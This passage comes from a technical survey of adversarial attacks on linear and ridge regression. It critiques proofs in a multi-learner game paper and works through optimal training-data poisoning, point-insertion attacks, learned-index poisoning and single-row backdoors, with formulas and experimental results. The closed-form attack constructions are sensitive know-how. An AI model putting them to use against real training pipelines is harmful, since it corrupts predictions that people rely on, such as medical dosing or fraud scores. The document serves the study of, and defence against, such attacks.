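### A fourth-power penalty

The 2018 paper does not solve the exact game among the learners, because the inverse matrix in X* makes their costs intractable. It replaces each learner's cost with

c̃ᵢ = ‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + (β/λ²)‖z − y‖² Σⱼ(θⱼᵀθᵢ)².

The first term is the squared error on clean data. The second penalises learner *i* for large coefficients and for having a model similar to those of the other learners. When *j* = *i*, it contains the fourth power of the length of θᵢ.

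A rough calculation shows where this penalty comes from. If λ is large, the attacker changes little, and the altered inputs shift learner *i*'s predictions by about Σⱼ(z − Xθⱼ)(θⱼᵀθᵢ)/λ. If the models also fit the clean data well, Xθⱼ is close to y and the shift is about (z − y)Σⱼθⱼᵀθᵢ/λ. Its squared length is

‖z − y‖²(Σⱼθⱼᵀθᵢ)²/λ².

The paper's penalty sums the squares of the terms θⱼᵀθᵢ, whereas this expression squares their sum. For *n* identical learners, the sum of squares is *n*‖θ‖⁴ and the square of the sum is *n*²‖θ‖⁴. With five such learners and a weak attacker, the penalty is therefore about a fifth of the damage it approximates.

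The approximate game has exactly one equilibrium, in which all the learners choose the same model. The game is symmetric, meaning that all the learners have the same options and the same form of cost, so the paper uses a known theorem on symmetric games to show that this equilibrium exists. To prove that there is no other, it applies a condition published by Rosen in 1965, which requires the matrix of second derivatives of the learners' costs, with one block for each pair of learners, to have only positive eigenvalues. The paper writes this matrix as the sum of four parts. One has only positive eigenvalues because the features are linearly independent, and the other three have no negative ones. Unlike the 2009 argument about simultaneous games, this one is sound, because all four parts are symmetric matrices, so their sum also has only positive eigenvalues.

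There is also a shorter route to the same result. Write K for β‖z − y‖²/λ² and consider the single function

Σᵢ‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + K(Σᵢ‖θᵢ‖⁴ + Σ(θᵢᵀθⱼ)²),

where the last sum counts each pair of different learners once. Its gradient with respect to θᵢ is the same as the gradient of c̃ᵢ, so each learner who lowers its own cost also lowers this shared function. Rosen's matrix is the function's matrix of second derivatives, so the function is strictly convex. It has one minimum, and that minimum is the equilibrium. Putting the same θ in every place and dividing by *n* gives the problem that the paper solves:

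minimise ‖Xθ − y‖² + ((n + 1)/2)K‖θ‖⁴.

Each learner can solve this problem without communicating with the others, and adding learners does not make it harder. But each learner must know how many others there are and use the same values of β, λ and z as they do.

### The equilibrium as a ridge regression

Suppose that the equilibrium lies in the interior of the permitted set, so that the limits on θ play no role. The gradient of the function above is then zero:

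2Xᵀ(Xθ − y) + 2(n + 1)K‖θ‖²θ = 0.

Rearranging gives θ = (XᵀX + μI)⁻¹Xᵀy with

μ = (n + 1)β‖z − y‖²‖θ‖²/λ².

This is the ridge formula with a penalty weight μ that depends on θ. The equation for μ still has exactly one solution, because the ridge coefficients shrink as μ rises, so the right side falls while the left side rises. A learner can find the solution by fitting ordinary ridge regression for a range of values of μ and choosing the one that satisfies the equation. In the running example with β = 1, μ solves μ(1 + μ)² = n + 1, which gives μ ≈ 0.70 for one learner and 1.22 for five.

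The factor is *n* + 1 because each learner minimises only its own approximate cost. If the learners instead agreed on a common model that minimised their approximate costs together, the factor would be 2*n*, because each would also count the harm that its coefficients do to the others. With five learners, selfish behaviour therefore gives a factor of 6 instead of 10.

The game therefore uses information about the attacker to select one of the models that ridge regression can already produce. A learner who tunes μ by cross-validation on clean data selects a different one, suited to clean data. If the game's model does better under attack, this shows that the penalty tuned on clean data was a poor choice for attacked data, not that ridge regression is unsuitable. A more informative test would give the ridge learner the same knowledge of β, λ and z, and have it choose μ by its error on held-out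 data under a simulated attack. With a fine enough grid of μ values, that learner could choose the equilibrium model or a better one.

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two choices of penalty can differ widely. It tested kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear relative of ridge regression, on a data set about abalone, and measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. With penalties chosen by cross-validation, R² was 0.57 on clean inputs and fell to 0.26 when an attacker could shift each test input by a distance of up to 0.1. A model trained against a simulated attack of modest size scored 0.56 on clean inputs and 0.40 under the same test attack. Training against a simulated attack ten times as large lowered both scores, to 0.38 and 0.35.

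*Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) finds a similar mismatch in a two-stage method. The learner first uses a ridge model to predict responses for extra unlabelled data, then trains a second model to withstand attacks. In simulations, a small ridge penalty gave the best first model on clean data but not the most robust second model.

### Errors in two of the proofs

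The step from exact to approximate costs rests on an inequality that the paper calls Lemma 3. Checking it with simple numbers shows that it is false. With a single learner, write e = Xθ − y for the clean errors and s = ‖θ‖²/λ. The attacked squared error is then

‖e + s(z − y)‖²/(1 + s)².

The paper first drops the denominator, which is safe because it is at least 1. It then replaces ‖e + s(z − y)‖² with ‖e‖² + s²‖z − y‖², which omits the cross term 2s eᵀ(z − y). That term is positive whenever the attacker pushes the predictions further in the direction they are already wrong.

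With one data point and θ = x = 1, y = 0, z = 10 and λ = 10, the attacker changes x to 20/11 ≈ 1.82, which raises the squared error to 3.31. The lemma's supposed upper bound is only 2, the clean squared error of 1 plus a penalty of 1.

The theorem that builds on Lemma 3 is still true as stated, because its bound includes an unspecified positive constant, and on a bounded set of models a large enough constant covers any gap. But this makes the theorem uninformative, since the same argument would justify a bound with no penalty on θ. Minimising an upper bound helps a learner only if the bound is close to the true cost near the best models, and the theorem does not establish that.

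A correct bound is easy to derive for a single learner. The attacked error is a weighted average of e and z − y, with weight *a* = ‖θ‖²/(λ + ‖θ‖²) on the second. Squared length is a convex function, so the attacked squared error is at most (1 − a)‖e‖² + a‖z − y‖². Since *a* is at most ‖θ‖²/λ, the learner's full cost is at most

‖Xθ − y‖² + (β/λ)‖z − y‖²‖θ‖².

This is ridge regression with the fixed penalty μ = β‖z − y‖²/λ. The bound always holds but can be very loose. In the counterexample to Lemma 3, the bound is 11, more than three times the true cost.

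The cross term that the approximation omits is zero if the attacker wants to shift every prediction by the same amount and the clean errors average zero. Errors often average zero in regressions with an intercept, although the paper's model does not include one. A single data point is the worst case for the approximation, because no other errors can cancel its own.

The same mistake appears in Theorem 6, which claims that the equilibrium model is also the solution of a robust regression problem. The problem allows a disturbance matrix Δ whose effect Δθ can have any direction and a length of up to √c‖θ‖², where c = (n + 1)K/2. With r = y − Xθ as the vector of clean residuals, the theorem's proof puts the worst squared error at ‖r‖² + c‖θ‖⁴. But squared lengths add up in this way only when the vectors are at right angles, and the worst disturbance points along the residuals. The correct value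 is

(‖r‖ + √c‖θ‖²)²,

which is larger by 2√c‖r‖‖θ‖².

The paper models its proof on one in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008), where this problem does not arise because Xu and colleagues minimise the length of the residual vector instead of its squared length. The length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths, with equality when the vectors point the same way, so no cross term is lost. Ribeiro and colleagues use squared errors in their formula for an attacker with a length budget, but they keep the cross term because they square the sum.

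The mistake also undermines the theorem's conclusion. Minimising the correct worst case again gives ridge regression, but with μ = 2√c‖r‖ instead of 2c‖θ‖². In the running example with one learner and β = 1, c is 1 and the robust solution is θ = 0.5, whereas the equilibrium of the approximate game is θ = 0.590.

The set of permitted disturbances is also unusual because it depends on the learner's model, whereas robust regression normally fixes the set in advance. A feature with a coefficient of zero cannot be disturbed, and the limit on every other feature grows with its coefficient. If the set is instead fixed at the size that θ = 0.590 implies, the best coefficient in the running example is 1, which is the ordinary least squares estimate.

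### The approximation in the running example

With one learner, β = 1 and no ridge penalty, the approximate cost in the running example is (θ − 1)² + θ⁴ for both z = 0 and z = 2. The approximation depends on the attacker's target only through its squared distance from the true value, so it is the same whether the attacker pushes the prediction up or down by a given amount. Minimising it gives θ ≈ 0.590 in both cases.

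For z = 2 this is almost as good as the exact solution of 0.618. For z = 0 its cost is 0.316, which is worse than doing nothing, since least squares is optimal there with a cost of 0.25. The learner moves away from least squares because the approximate cost of that model is 1, four times the true figure.

The results change as the number of learners grows. In the table, all the learners use the same θ, and the last column gives the lowest cost possible with a common θ.

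| Learners | Target z | θ from the approximation | Cost | Cost of least squares (θ = 1) | Lowest cost with a common θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.316 | 0.250 | 0.250 at θ = 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.590 | 0.002 | 0.250 | 0 at θ = 0.618 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.537 | 0.435 | 0.444 | 0.418 at θ = 0.707 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.537 | 0.005 | 0.444 | 0 at θ = 0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.451 | 0.603 | 0.694 | 0.603 at θ = 0.447 |
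| 5 | 2 | 0.451 | 0.054 | 0.694 | 0 at θ = 0.358 |

With five learners, the approximation beats least squares for both targets and is nearly optimal for z = 0. The near-optimal result is partly a coincidence. The best common coefficient for z = 0 is 1/√n, while the approximate one falls more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/∛n, and the two cross near n = 5.

The approximate solution is also not an equilibrium of the exact game. Suppose five learners face the attacker with z = 0 and all use 0.451. A learner who switched to 1.346 would cut its own squared error from 0.60 to 0.40 and raise everyone else's to 0.77. In this case, the learners do well if they all use the approximate solution, but each has a strong incentive to deviate.

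Learners who can make a binding agreement to use the same model do not need the approximation, because they then face a single-learner game with modification cost λ/*n*. When every input comes from an attacker and there is no ridge penalty, the exact solvers described earlier, such as those Wei and colleagues compare, apply directly.

### Experiments on wine, houses and PDF files

*Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* tests the approximate equilibrium on three data sets with five learners each, using half of each data set for training and half for testing. The paper computes the attacker's best response on the test inputs and measures the root mean squared error, with weight β on altered inputs and 1 − β on clean ones. It compares the equilibrium model with least squares, lasso and ridge regression, using cross-validation to choose the lasso and ridge penalties. The wine results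 are averages over 50 random splits.

| Data | What the attacker wants | Learners' estimates in the main test with wrong information |
|---|---|---|
| 1,599 red wines, 11 features, quality scores from 0 to 10 | Scores 4.05 points above the true ones (five standard deviations), capped at 10 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
| 506 Boston districts, 13 features, median house prices averaging 22.53 | Prices 18.4 above the true ones (two standard deviations) | λ = 0.1, β = 0.3 |
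| 6,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, with scores from 0 to 10 for how suspicious they look | Scores of malicious files 5.32 points below the true ones (two standard deviations) | λ = 1.5, β = 0.5 |

In the most favourable test, the learners knew β, λ and z exactly. The equilibrium model then had clearly lower errors under attack than the other three methods on the wine data, and the results were similar on the house-price and PDF data. With no attack (β = 0), lasso did better than the equilibrium model on the PDF data, as expected, since cross-validation chooses a penalty for clean data.

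The experimenters then gave the learners wrong information. On the wine data, the learners assumed a strong and frequent attacker, while the true λ and β varied. They also guessed the size of the shift the attacker wanted, drawing it at random from either 0 to 4.05 or 4.05 to 10. The equilibrium model still had the lowest errors in every case. On the house prices, it was at least as accurate under attack as the alternatives and fell behind only at β = 0.

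The ridge formula helps explain why wrong estimates did so little harm. The estimates of β, λ and z affect the model only through the number β‖z − y‖²/λ², so errors in them can cancel. The penalty also grows slowly with that number, because a larger penalty shrinks θ, and the penalty is proportional to ‖θ‖². A learner who assumes λ = 0.5 and β = 0.8 when the truth is λ = 1 and β = 0.4 overestimates the number eightfold, but in the running example with one learner, this raises μ only from 0.70 to 1.90.

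On the house-price data, which the longer version of the paper reports in full, lasso and ridge regression surprisingly did worse than unpenalised least squares when a large share of the inputs came from the attacker. The paper suggests that regularised models can degrade quickly when the penalty is too small for the attack. This explanation is incomplete for ridge regression. The ridge coefficient vector is never longer than the least-squares vector fitted to the same data, so the attacker has no more leverage over it. If the clean errors were zero, ridge could not do worse. The additional error must therefore involve the way the model's clean errors combine with the attack, which the approximation omits by dropping the cross term.

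For the PDF files, the experimenters extracted 135 features and reduced them to 10 principal components, which are combinations of features that capture most of the variation. The simulated attacker can change these components directly and without limits, whereas a real attacker has to edit a file that must still open and cause harm. The simulated attacker wants each harmless file to receive its true score. If the attack formula applies to every test file, as the description suggests, it makes the predictions for harmless files more accurate. This lowers the average error and makes the attack look milder than it is for the malicious files.

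On the PDF and wine data, learners who overestimated the attacker did better than those who underestimated it, and the paper recommends overestimating the attacker by assuming a small λ, a large β and an exaggerated target. Benfield and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their experiments with altered wine and housing data, where learners who prepared for too many altered rows lost accuracy. The abalone results also show that preparing for too strong an attack can reduce accuracy, even when an attack occurs. Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the attacker therefore depends on how often attacks occur and how much the extra shrinkage reduces accuracy on honest inputs.

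## Attacks on the training data before the model is fitted

In a training-data attack, the attacker alters or adds training rows before the learner fits ridge regression to them, but leaves future inputs unchanged. The learner's solution, θ = (XᵀX + μI)⁻¹Xᵀy, is unique for every positive μ, so the attacker doesn't have to guess which of several equally good models the learner will choose.

The formula is linear in the response values y, so an attacker who falsifies only the responses can often find the best attack exactly. The features appear in it twice, once inside the inverse, so the problem becomes nonconvex when the attacker also chooses features. Most published attacks of this kind rely on local search.

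### False response values

Write M for the matrix (XᵀX + μI)⁻¹Xᵀ, and let δ be the vector of changes that the attacker makes to the training responses. The learner then fits

θ = M(y + δ) = θ₀ + Mδ,

where θ₀ is the model that honest data would have produced.

Suppose the attacker wants the learner to end up with a particular model θ*. It minimises

‖θ₀ + Mδ − θ*‖² + λ‖δ‖²,

where λ is again the modification cost, applied here to changes in responses. Setting the gradient to zero gives Mᵀ(Mδ − (θ* − θ₀)) + λδ = 0, so the best attack is

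δ = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹Mᵀ(θ* − θ₀).

This is the ridge formula again, with M as the feature matrix, the desired change in the model as the response and λ as the penalty. The problem is strictly convex, so this solution is unique.

In the three-shop example, with floor areas of 1, 2 and 3 and a ridge penalty of 2, honest data give a slope of 28/16 = 1.75. An attacker who wants a slope of 2.625, however large the change to the data, would add 1, 2 and 3 to the three demands, since (28 + 14)/16 = 2.625. This is the smallest change that reaches the target, with a squared length of 14. Falsifying only the middle shop's demand would require adding 7 to it, with a squared length of 49. If λ is about 0.055, the attacker makes only half the smallest change, adding 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the slope rises to about 2.19.

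With several features, some directions are easier to corrupt than others. Along a principal direction in which the data have spread σ², a change of length 1 in the responses moves the coefficient by at most σ/(σ² + μ), where μ is the ridge penalty. With μ = 1, this limit is about 0.1 when σ² = 100 and 0.5 when σ² = 1. The coefficient is hard to move when the data are widely spread, because a large shift would fit many of the uncorrupted responses badly.

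An attacker may care about only one future prediction, at an input x₀ for which it has a target z. The prediction is θ₀ᵀx₀ + wᵀδ, where w = Mᵀx₀ lists the weight of each training response in that prediction. The best attack is

δ = w(z − θ₀ᵀx₀)/(λ + ‖w‖²).

This has the same form as the best response of an attacker who alters the input of a fitted model, with w in place of θ. Unlike an altered input, false training responses usually also change the predictions for everyone else.

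### The most damaging responses within a budget

A hostile attacker has no preferred model and simply wants large errors. Suppose it measures the damage on clean rows X_c with true values y_c, and can make any change δ of length up to ρ. It maximises

‖X_c(θ₀ + Mδ) − y_c‖² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ.

With G = X_cM and r = X_cθ₀ − y_c, the objective becomes ‖r + Gδ‖². Optimising a quadratic function over a ball is called a trust-region problem, after a family of algorithms that trust an approximation only within a limited distance. Maximising a convex function usually creates several local maxima, but here a test can identify the global one. A change δ of length ρ is a global maximum exactly when some number ν satisfies

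(νI − GᵀG)δ = Gᵀr, where νI − GᵀG has no negative eigenvalue.

The same condition identifies the learner's best model on the sphere in the learner-first game, except that the signs are reversed here because the attacker is maximising. The attacker finds δ by searching over values of ν above the largest eigenvalue of GᵀG. In this range, the length of (νI − GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀr falls as ν rises, so bisection finds the ν that gives a length of ρ. In a special case, the length stays below ρ throughout this range. The attacker then sets ν equal to the largest eigenvalue and adds a multiple of the matching eigenvector to bring the length up to ρ.

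In the three-shop example, with ρ = √14 and damage measured on the shops' honest demands, the attacker can add 1, 2 and 3 to the demands or subtract the same amounts. Adding them raises the slope to 2.625 and the squared error from 3.875 to 8.5. Subtracting them lowers the slope to 0.875 and raises the squared error to 20.7. Both are local maxima, but only the second passes the test, because its ν of 0.98 is above the largest eigenvalue of 0.77, while the first has a ν of 0.55. Lowering the slope does more harm because the ridge penalty has already pulled it below the least-squares value of 2.

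The difficulty of finding the best attack depends on how the changes are limited. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack changes only one response, so the attacker can try the full change on each response in both directions and keep the most damaging result. If each response has its own permitted range, the maximum lies at a corner of a box, where every response is at one end of its range. With 300 training rows there are 2³⁰⁰ corners, and maximising a convex quadratic over a box is NP-hard in general.

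The exact solutions also depend on the ridge penalty. Under a lasso penalty, θ is only piecewise linear in the responses, because coefficients switch between zero and nonzero values as the data change. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) uses response poisoning to test a general bilevel algorithm. The attacker can alter every training response within a total budget and tries to maximise the error on a clean validation set. The attacker knows the learner's two regularisation weights, which are fixed. In the reported experiments, the poisoning remained effective on a separate test set.

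### Adding one point

An attacker who cannot touch existing records may still be able to submit a new one. Let A = XᵀX + μI, and suppose the attacker adds a row with features x and response y. The new model satisfies

(A + xxᵀ)θ = Aθ₀ + yx.

Rearranging gives θ = θ₀ + A⁻¹x(y − θᵀx). The bracket is the error that the new model makes on the added point, and it is a single unknown number. Multiplying both sides by xᵀ and solving for it gives (y − θ₀ᵀx)/(1 + h), where h = xᵀA⁻¹x. The model after the attack is therefore

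θ = θ₀ + A⁻¹x(y − θ₀ᵀx)/(1 + h).

Adding a training point is called a rank-one update because the new row changes the matrix A by the product of two vectors. The size of the resulting shift in the fitted model depends on how far the point lies from the old model's prediction and on how weakly the existing data constrain the model in the direction x.

For example, suppose there is one feature, with XᵀX + μ = 10 and a coefficient of θ₀ = 1. Adding a point with x = 1 and y = 5 moves the coefficient by 0.1 × 4/1.1, from 1 to about 1.364.

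For fixed features x, the new model is linear in the false response y. Its squared error on clean data is therefore a convex quadratic in y, which reaches its maximum over an interval at one of the ends. If y can be anything from 0 to 5, the attacker only needs to compare y = 0, which gives θ = 0.909, with y = 5. Similarly, when the attacker adds several points with fixed features, the worst combination puts each response at one end of its range, but with 60 points there are 2⁶⁰ combinations to compare.

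The features behave differently. With y = 5 in the example, the coefficient after the attack is

θ = (10 + 5x)/(10 + x²).

| Feature x of the added point | Coefficient θ | Distance from the honest value of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.364 | 0.364 |
| 1.74 | 1.435 | 0.435 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.455 |

At x = 5 the added point lies on the old line, so it has no effect. Further out, the point has so much influence that the new line has to pass close to it, which flattens the slope. An attacker who starts at x = 1 and improves x in small steps will stop at 1.74, although x = 10 moves the coefficient slightly further.

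The attacker's best feature values need not lie at the edge of their allowed range. For example, if x must stay between 0 and 2 and y between 0 and 5, the poisoning point that moves the coefficient furthest has y = 5 but x ≈ 1.74, which is inside its range.

*Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) gives a closed-form solution for an attacker who adds one point, within an energy budget, to change one chosen coefficient. In the example, if x² + y² can be at most 26, its value at the point (1, 5), the attacker maximises (10 + xy)/(10 + x²). This is a ratio of two quadratics, so finding its maximum reduces to an eigenvalue calculation. The best point is about (1.55, 4.86), which raises the coefficient to 1.413, compared with 1.364 for (1, 5).

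Li and colleagues then consider an attacker who wants to change one coefficient, for example to make a feature look important, while disturbing the others as little as possible. They design the attack with a semidefinite relaxation, which replaces the nonconvex problem with a convex one that has looser constraints. They also study a stronger attacker who can add a rank-one matrix to the whole feature matrix and who optimises the parts of that rank-one matrix in turn.

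### Adding many points

With many added points, the attacker chooses a matrix of false features X_p and a vector of false responses y_p. It maximises the error on clean data subject to

(XᵀX + X_pᵀX_p + μI)θ = Xᵀy + X_pᵀy_p.

This equation sets the learner's gradient to zero. Because the learner's problem is strictly convex, the equation can replace it, which turns the bilevel problem into a single-level one. The single-level problem is nonconvex because the term X_pᵀX_pθ multiplies three unknowns together.

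Differentiating the same equation shows how the model reacts when the attacker moves one false row x by a small amount dx:

dθ = A_p⁻¹((y − θᵀx)dx − x(θᵀdx)),

where A_p is the matrix in brackets in the equation above. In the one-feature example, at x = 1 and y = 5, this gives (3.636 − 1.364)/11 ≈ 0.207 per unit of x.

Jagielski and colleagues built their 2018 attacks on this gradient. They copied randomly chosen training rows and replaced each response y, scaled to between 0 and 1, with 1 − y or with 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1. Their algorithm then moved one false row at a time in the direction that increased the error, kept it within the permitted range and refitted the model. It stopped when the error no longer grew noticeably, so it was guaranteed to reach at best a local maximum. The algorithm could also adjust the responses, whereas earlier attacks on classifiers kept the false labels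 fixed.

The experiments used data on house sales, peer-to-peer loans and patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. The researchers took 1,400 records from each data set, used a third of them for training, and added enough false rows to make up between 4% and 20% of the resulting training set.

On the house data, the best attack multiplied the mean squared error of ridge regression by about 60. This may be partly because the training set had roughly 467 rows and 275 features, so the unpoisoned data covered many directions in feature space poorly. Jagielski and colleagues noticed that attacks did relatively less harm on the loan data, where a linear model fitted badly even before the attack.

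With 20% false rows in the warfarin data, the ridge model's predicted dose changed by at least 151% for half of the patients and by at least 460% for a tenth of them. The paper highlights the corresponding figures for the lasso, 139% and 359%. These are simulated predictions, and no patient received the altered doses.

A faster attack, which needed much less information, drew false rows from a normal distribution with the same means and covariances as the training data. It then rounded the features to 0 or 1 and set the response to whichever extreme did more damage. On the warfarin and loan data, it damaged ridge regression about as much as the optimised attack did. On the house data, it took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds for the optimised attack. Rounding the responses is justified mathematically, but rounding the features is based on the observation that the most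 effective points tended to lie near corners.

The optimised attack also worked when the attacker designed it on a substitute data set. It caused 1.3 times the error of the original attack on the warfarin data and 1.1 times on the loan data, but only about half on the housing data.

### Categorical features

Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, solved the single-level problem with a commercial solver instead of following the gradient one row at a time. One version of their attack optimises all the false rows at once, while another adds them in batches and optimises each batch in turn. Their attacks did more damage than an earlier benchmark attack on two data sets, but optimised only the numerical features.

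Many data sets also contain categorical features, such as the neighbourhood of a house. Analysts usually give each category its own column, with a 1 for rows in that category and a 0 for the others. The attacker must therefore put each false row in exactly one neighbourhood, since 0.4 in one and 0.6 in another would make no sense. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) include this requirement as a constraint in the attacker's problem. The false responses stay fixed at 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1, and the attacker chooses the features to maximise the ridge model's error on the clean training rows.

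Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the numerical features with a local solver, one batch of false rows at a time, while keeping all the other false rows in the training set. Then, for each false row, it tries the categories with the highest fitted coefficients, which maximise the row's prediction, and those with the lowest, which minimise it. It keeps whichever set puts the prediction further from the false response, provided that the damage increases. This rule is sensible because the rank-one update shows that a point changes the fitted model more when its response is further from the model's prediction.

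The experiments used two data sets from the 2018 study, with 300 training rows and 500 test rows from each. The house data had 35 numerical and 19 categorical features, and the health data had 3 numerical and 38 categorical features. The table gives the mean squared error on the test rows, averaged over ten runs.

| Data | Poisoning rate | Şuvak and colleagues' attack | Guedes-Ayala and colleagues' attack | Difference |
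|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | 4% | 0.0118 | 0.0125 | 5.2% |
| Houses | 12% | 0.0191 | 0.0201 | 5.5% |
| Houses | 20% | 0.0290 | 0.0304 | 4.6% |
| Health | 4% | 0.0041 | 0.0042 | 3.6% |
| Health | 12% | 0.0122 | 0.0124 | 1.9% |
| Health | 20% | 0.0254 | 0.0257 | 1.2% |

The responses are on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.0304 corresponds to a typical miss of about 17% of the full price range. The poisoning rate affects the error far more than the choice between the two attacks. Raising it from 4% to 20% multiplies the error by about 2.4 on the house data and by 6 on the health data. The comparison includes no model fitted to clean data, so it shows how the attacks differ but not how much total damage they do.

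Part of the gain on the house data comes from the way the numerical features are optimised. When Guedes-Ayala and colleagues changed only that optimisation, the training error rose by 1.7% to 4.8% in most cases, and by 6.0% at a rate of 8%. The full method raised it by 4.9% to 8.8%. On the health data, which has only three numerical features, this change made almost no difference, so the categories account for nearly all of the improvement of 0.9% to 4.2%.

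### How close the attacks come to the worst case

A local solver can find a harmful attack but cannot prove that it is the most harmful one possible. That proof requires an upper bound on the damage any attack can do. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues found that the solver Gurobi could reach a proven optimum only for toy problems, with one false row and at most two features of each type. With up to three false rows, it was already slow to improve on its first solutions.

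Solvers prove such limits by dividing the range of each unknown into smaller and smaller pieces, so they need a bound on the size of the coefficients. The theorem that Guedes-Ayala and colleagues state for this purpose is false in general. It bounds every coefficient by σ/(σ² + μ) times a quantity that depends on the responses, where σ is a singular value of the clean feature matrix, a measure of how much the clean data spread in one direction. The proof relies on this fraction shrinking as σ grows, which happens only when σ is larger than √μ.

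The theorem fails for a single feature that is zero in every clean row. Here σ is zero, so the theorem implies that the coefficient must be zero. But an attacker can add a row in which the feature is 1 and the response is unusual, and the learner will then fit a nonzero coefficient. The fraction never exceeds 1/(2√μ), whatever the data, and this gives a correct limit. The error does not invalidate the attacks in the table, because the researchers measured their damage directly. But a solver with too narrow a range can miss stronger attacks, and even the toy solutions are proven optimal only within that range.

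Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt tried to find upper bounds more systematically in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026). Their learner fits a logistic classifier with a ridge penalty, and the attacker chooses the features of added points whose labels are fixed. They rewrote the problem so that the only nonconvex parts are products of two bounded unknowns. They ran two formulations, each with two sets of limits on the unknowns, on eight data sets at poisoning rates of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.

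The solver did not prove any attack optimal within the one-hour limit in any of the 128 runs. With the new formulation, the upper bound on damage was between 4% and 78% above the damage from the best known attack. With the direct formulation, the gap reached 227%. On a set of breast-cancer biopsies at a poisoning rate of 5%, for example, the best known attack raised the classifier's total loss on the clean training data to 45.6, and the solver could prove only that no attack would raise it above 73.8.

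The gap may be due more to loose bounds than to weak attacks. When different formulations found an attack on the same problem, the damage was within 6% of the best result. A local solver took less than a second on average to find an attack on seven of the eight data sets, including five random starts, and the resulting attacks lowered the classifier's accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

### A regression in which upper bounds are tight

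Better bounds are possible when the model is simple enough. A database can find a record by predicting its position in a sorted list, then searching nearby. In a *learned index*, a regression line may make this prediction, with the record's key (such as an identification number) as the input and the key's rank in the list as the response. The line therefore approximates the cumulative distribution of the keys.

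Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, study an attacker who inserts false keys before the learner fits the line. The model has one feature and no ridge penalty. The keys are distinct whole numbers, the attacker knows all of them, and every false key must lie between the smallest and largest honest key. The response values are ranks, so the attacker cannot choose them freely, and inserting a key raises the rank of every larger key by one. The attacker tries to maximise the mean squared error on the honest and false keys together, since a larger error means a longer search.

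Sato and colleagues prove that the best single false key always lies next to an honest one. As a false key moves across the gap between two honest keys, the error can rise all the way, fall all the way, or fall and then rise, so it is largest at one end of the gap. An attacker can therefore find the best key by checking only the ends of each gap. Earlier researchers had used this method without proof.

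In their example, the honest keys are 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, and the mean squared error is 0.128. The best single insertion is 12, which raises the error to 0.298. If the attacker keeps 12, the best second key is 10, which raises the error to 0.560. Inserting 37 and 38 instead of 12 and 10 raises it to 0.602, so adding the best key one at a time is not always optimal, contrary to what earlier experiments had suggested. The researchers prove that in every optimal attack, each false key belongs to an unbroken run of keys that touches an honest one.

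To find an upper bound on the damage from many false keys, the researchers change the order of moves so that the learner commits to the slope of the line before the attacker chooses the keys. The learner does no better in this game than in the real one, where it fits the slope after the attack, so its error here is at least as large as the real error. They also let the attacker repeat keys, which can only help it. For a fixed positive slope, the most damaging attack then puts all the false keys on one existing key or divides them between the two ends of the list. This leaves few enough cases for a computer to check quickly.

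Across 3,000 test cases, the upper bound was on average 3% above the error from adding the best key one at a time, and never more than 25% above it. In problems small enough to solve exactly, the one-at-a-time attack reached at least 93% of the optimum. When the number of false keys was 20% of the number of honest ones, lookups took up to 1.6 times as long.

### One point that plants a backdoor

A *backdoor* attack combines training-data poisoning with test-time manipulation. The attacker adds training rows that make the model respond to a trigger, then later adds the trigger to an input to change its prediction. Predictions for inputs without the trigger should stay nearly the same.

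The rank-one update shows how one row can do this in ridge regression. Suppose that an insurer's form has an optional field that every honest customer leaves at zero. The attacker submits a row x_p that is zero everywhere except in that field, with response y_p. Since x_p is at right angles to all the honest rows, the update simplifies to

θ = θ₀ + x_p y_p/(μ + ‖x_p‖²).

Honest customers get exactly the same predictions as before. But adding α times x_p to any customer's features changes that customer's prediction by

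αy_p‖x_p‖²/(μ + ‖x_p‖²).

With μ = 1, ‖x_p‖ = 3 and y_p = 5, adding x_p once raises the prediction by 4.5. The formula does not include the number of honest customers, so a larger data set offers no protection if nobody else uses the field.

Real data rarely leave a direction completely empty. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that a single false row can still plant a backdoor with high probability. Their attacker picks a random direction, which is likely to be nearly at right angles to each honest row when there are many features. The attacker does not know the individual training rows, but knows the number of rows n, the greatest length R that an honest input can have, the learning algorithm, the regularisation strength and the model's output range. In regression, the attacker must also be able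 to query the poisoned model.

The guarantee can require an extreme training point. For a linear classifier, the length of the false row must exceed

½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)),

where τ limits the absolute cosine of the angle between the random direction and any honest row, and C is the weight on the classifier's loss relative to its penalty. With n = 1,000, τ = 0.1, and R and C both equal to 1, the false row must be about 100 times as long as the longest permitted honest input. A simple check on the size of the inputs would catch it. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave the question of detection aside.

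In theory, the poisoned data have little effect on predictions for honest inputs. If the honest data have zero mean and no variation in the chosen direction, the clean and poisoned linear models make identical predictions for them. For more general distributions, the researchers prove that the difference in expected error between the best predictors for clean and poisoned data shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

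In experiments on seven data sets, including emails, images and abalone measurements, the attacks succeeded every time, even with a false row much shorter than the theorem requires. They caused no observable loss of accuracy on honest inputs.

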